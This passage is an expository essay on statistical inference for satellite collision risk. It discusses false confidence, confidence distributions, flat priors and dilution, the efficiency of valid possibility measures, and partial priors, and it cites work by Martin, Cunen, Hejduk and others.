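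To see why, draw a straight line that touches the circle of radius 1 at the true position. Over repeated measurements, the probability that the position lies beyond this line is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so it is above 0.95 only 5% of the time. The area outside the circle includes everything beyond the line and more, so its probability is always higher. "No collision" is a claim of this sort, because it means that the satellites' relative position lies outside a circle.

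The claim that θ is greater than 0 has a straight boundary. If it is false, its flat-prior probability reaches 0.975 at most 2.5% of the time, so lowering 0.975 to 0.95 has no benefit for this claim. The lower number is needed for a guarantee that covers all other claims too. Martin suspects that all non-linear claims are subject to at least mild false confidence, but nobody has yet worked out exactly which claims are and how badly.

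In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) solve the satellite problem with an additive method. They construct a distribution for the distance directly from how measured distances vary, instead of deriving it from a distribution for the position. In their simulations the satellites only just collide, and the method gives "no collision" a confidence above 0.95 in only 5% of data sets, however noisy the data. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) explains that the theorem does not apply because the distribution puts some of its probability on a single point, a distance of exactly 0. In one example from Cunen and colleagues, the total confidence in a collision is 0.22, of which 0.14 is on that point.

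This works well for someone who only wants to know whether the satellites will collide, but it does not protect every claim about the distance. This is because the distribution has an ordinary density away from 0, so we can repeat the proof with a tiny interval around the true distance. An analyst also has to construct a new distribution for each quantity of interest, whereas a single possibility measure covers them all.

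### Being right on average

A Bayesian can reply that the theorem addresses the wrong question. Suppose the prior correctly describes how often satellites pass at each distance. Then, of all the passes with a calculated collision probability of 0.001, one in a thousand will end in a collision. Most collisions may still follow a low calculated probability, because collisions are rare and poor data seldom identify them. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are there, they are probably not side by side, although we have no evidence that they are far apart.

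This reply is correct for a real prior, but the standard calculation uses a flat one. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman point out that a flat prior over an infinite plane in effect assumes that no collision will happen. They tried to estimate a better prior from Hubble Space Telescope records, but the result fitted the data so badly that they suspected a mistake in their own work. They expected the flat prior to understate the long-run risk, but for one satellite it gave a much higher total than a model of orbital debris did. So it is unclear whether collision probabilities are right on average or, if they are wrong, whether they are too high or too low.

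Morris and colleagues also calculated that operators who acted on every collision probability above 0.0001 would detect an average of 71%, 39% and 70% of direct hits in three missions. Acting whenever the p-value for a direct hit is at least 0.0001 would instead detect 99.99% of them, however noisy the data, but a preliminary NASA analysis found that this would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Raising the p-value threshold to 0.1 would require fewer manoeuvres and still detect about 90% of direct hits.

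Hejduk and colleagues tested a rule based on 95% confidence regions, using past passes with diluted probabilities. One day before the closest approach, the usual rule would have required 33 manoeuvres and the new one 335. They argue that operators should not move a satellite without positive evidence of danger, since manoeuvres carry risks and about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track anyway. This is a strong argument about what operators should do, but it does not make a diluted probability good evidence of safety. An operator can accept that the data do not rule out a collision and still decide to leave the satellite where it is.

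### Precision, computation and partial priors

A method that always gives every uncertain claim necessity 0 and possibility 1 meets the validity guarantee but is useless. Valid methods must therefore also be judged on efficiency, meaning how informative they are. Martin reports a 2025 theorem, proved with Jonathan Williams, that under the usual conditions the possibilities approach a normal-shaped curve as the data accumulate. The curve is as narrow as the classical limit on precision allows, so requiring validity loses no precision in very large samples.

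*Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) provides a way to compare valid methods in small samples. Any nested family of confidence regions produces a valid possibility measure, so there are many to choose from. We could, for example, rank the values of θ from high to low instead of by likelihood. For the reading of 1.96, this raises the necessity of "greater than 0" to 0.975 but sets no upper limit on θ. Raner chooses a penalty, such as the width of the interval of values that remain possible, and averages it over all levels of possibility and all data sets. The average width here is 1.6 for the likelihood ranking and infinite for the other. Raner also proves that for normal measurements the usual possibilities minimize the worst-case average penalty when the penalty depends only on distance from the true value. The best method depends on the penalty, however, and a method that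 is best for estimating θ may not be best for θ².

Extra unknowns also reduce precision. Martin analyses Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, whose heights differed by 20.93 eighths of an inch on average. Both the true average difference and the amount of variation are unknown. If we rank pairs of values for these two unknowns and then take the largest possibility for each average, an average of 0 gets a possibility of about 0.12 by a large-sample approximation. If we rank the averages alone from the start, an average of 0 gets about 0.05, the usual p-value. Both methods are valid, but the second is more informative. It works less well when there are many extra unknowns, and statisticians have so far dealt with those problems case by case.

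The method takes more computation than an ordinary p-value because it needs a possibility for every value of the parameter. The direct approach simulates many data sets for each value on a fine grid, so the computation grows quickly as parameters are added. Martin describes faster approximations, but scaling the method to many parameters remains an open problem.

The construction also assumes that we know nothing about θ beforehand, which Martin admits is rare. Someone with partial knowledge could state it as a set of priors instead of ignoring it or inventing a complete prior. Martin reports that such knowledge can make the conclusions more precise while keeping them valid, but in 2025 the details were still in a series of working papers. Raner notes that with partial priors, a guarantee for each separate claim no longer ensures that the regions of possible values are confidence regions,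 so one has to decide which guarantee to require. Such a method would suit satellite operators, who know that collisions are rare but cannot say how often satellites pass at each distance.
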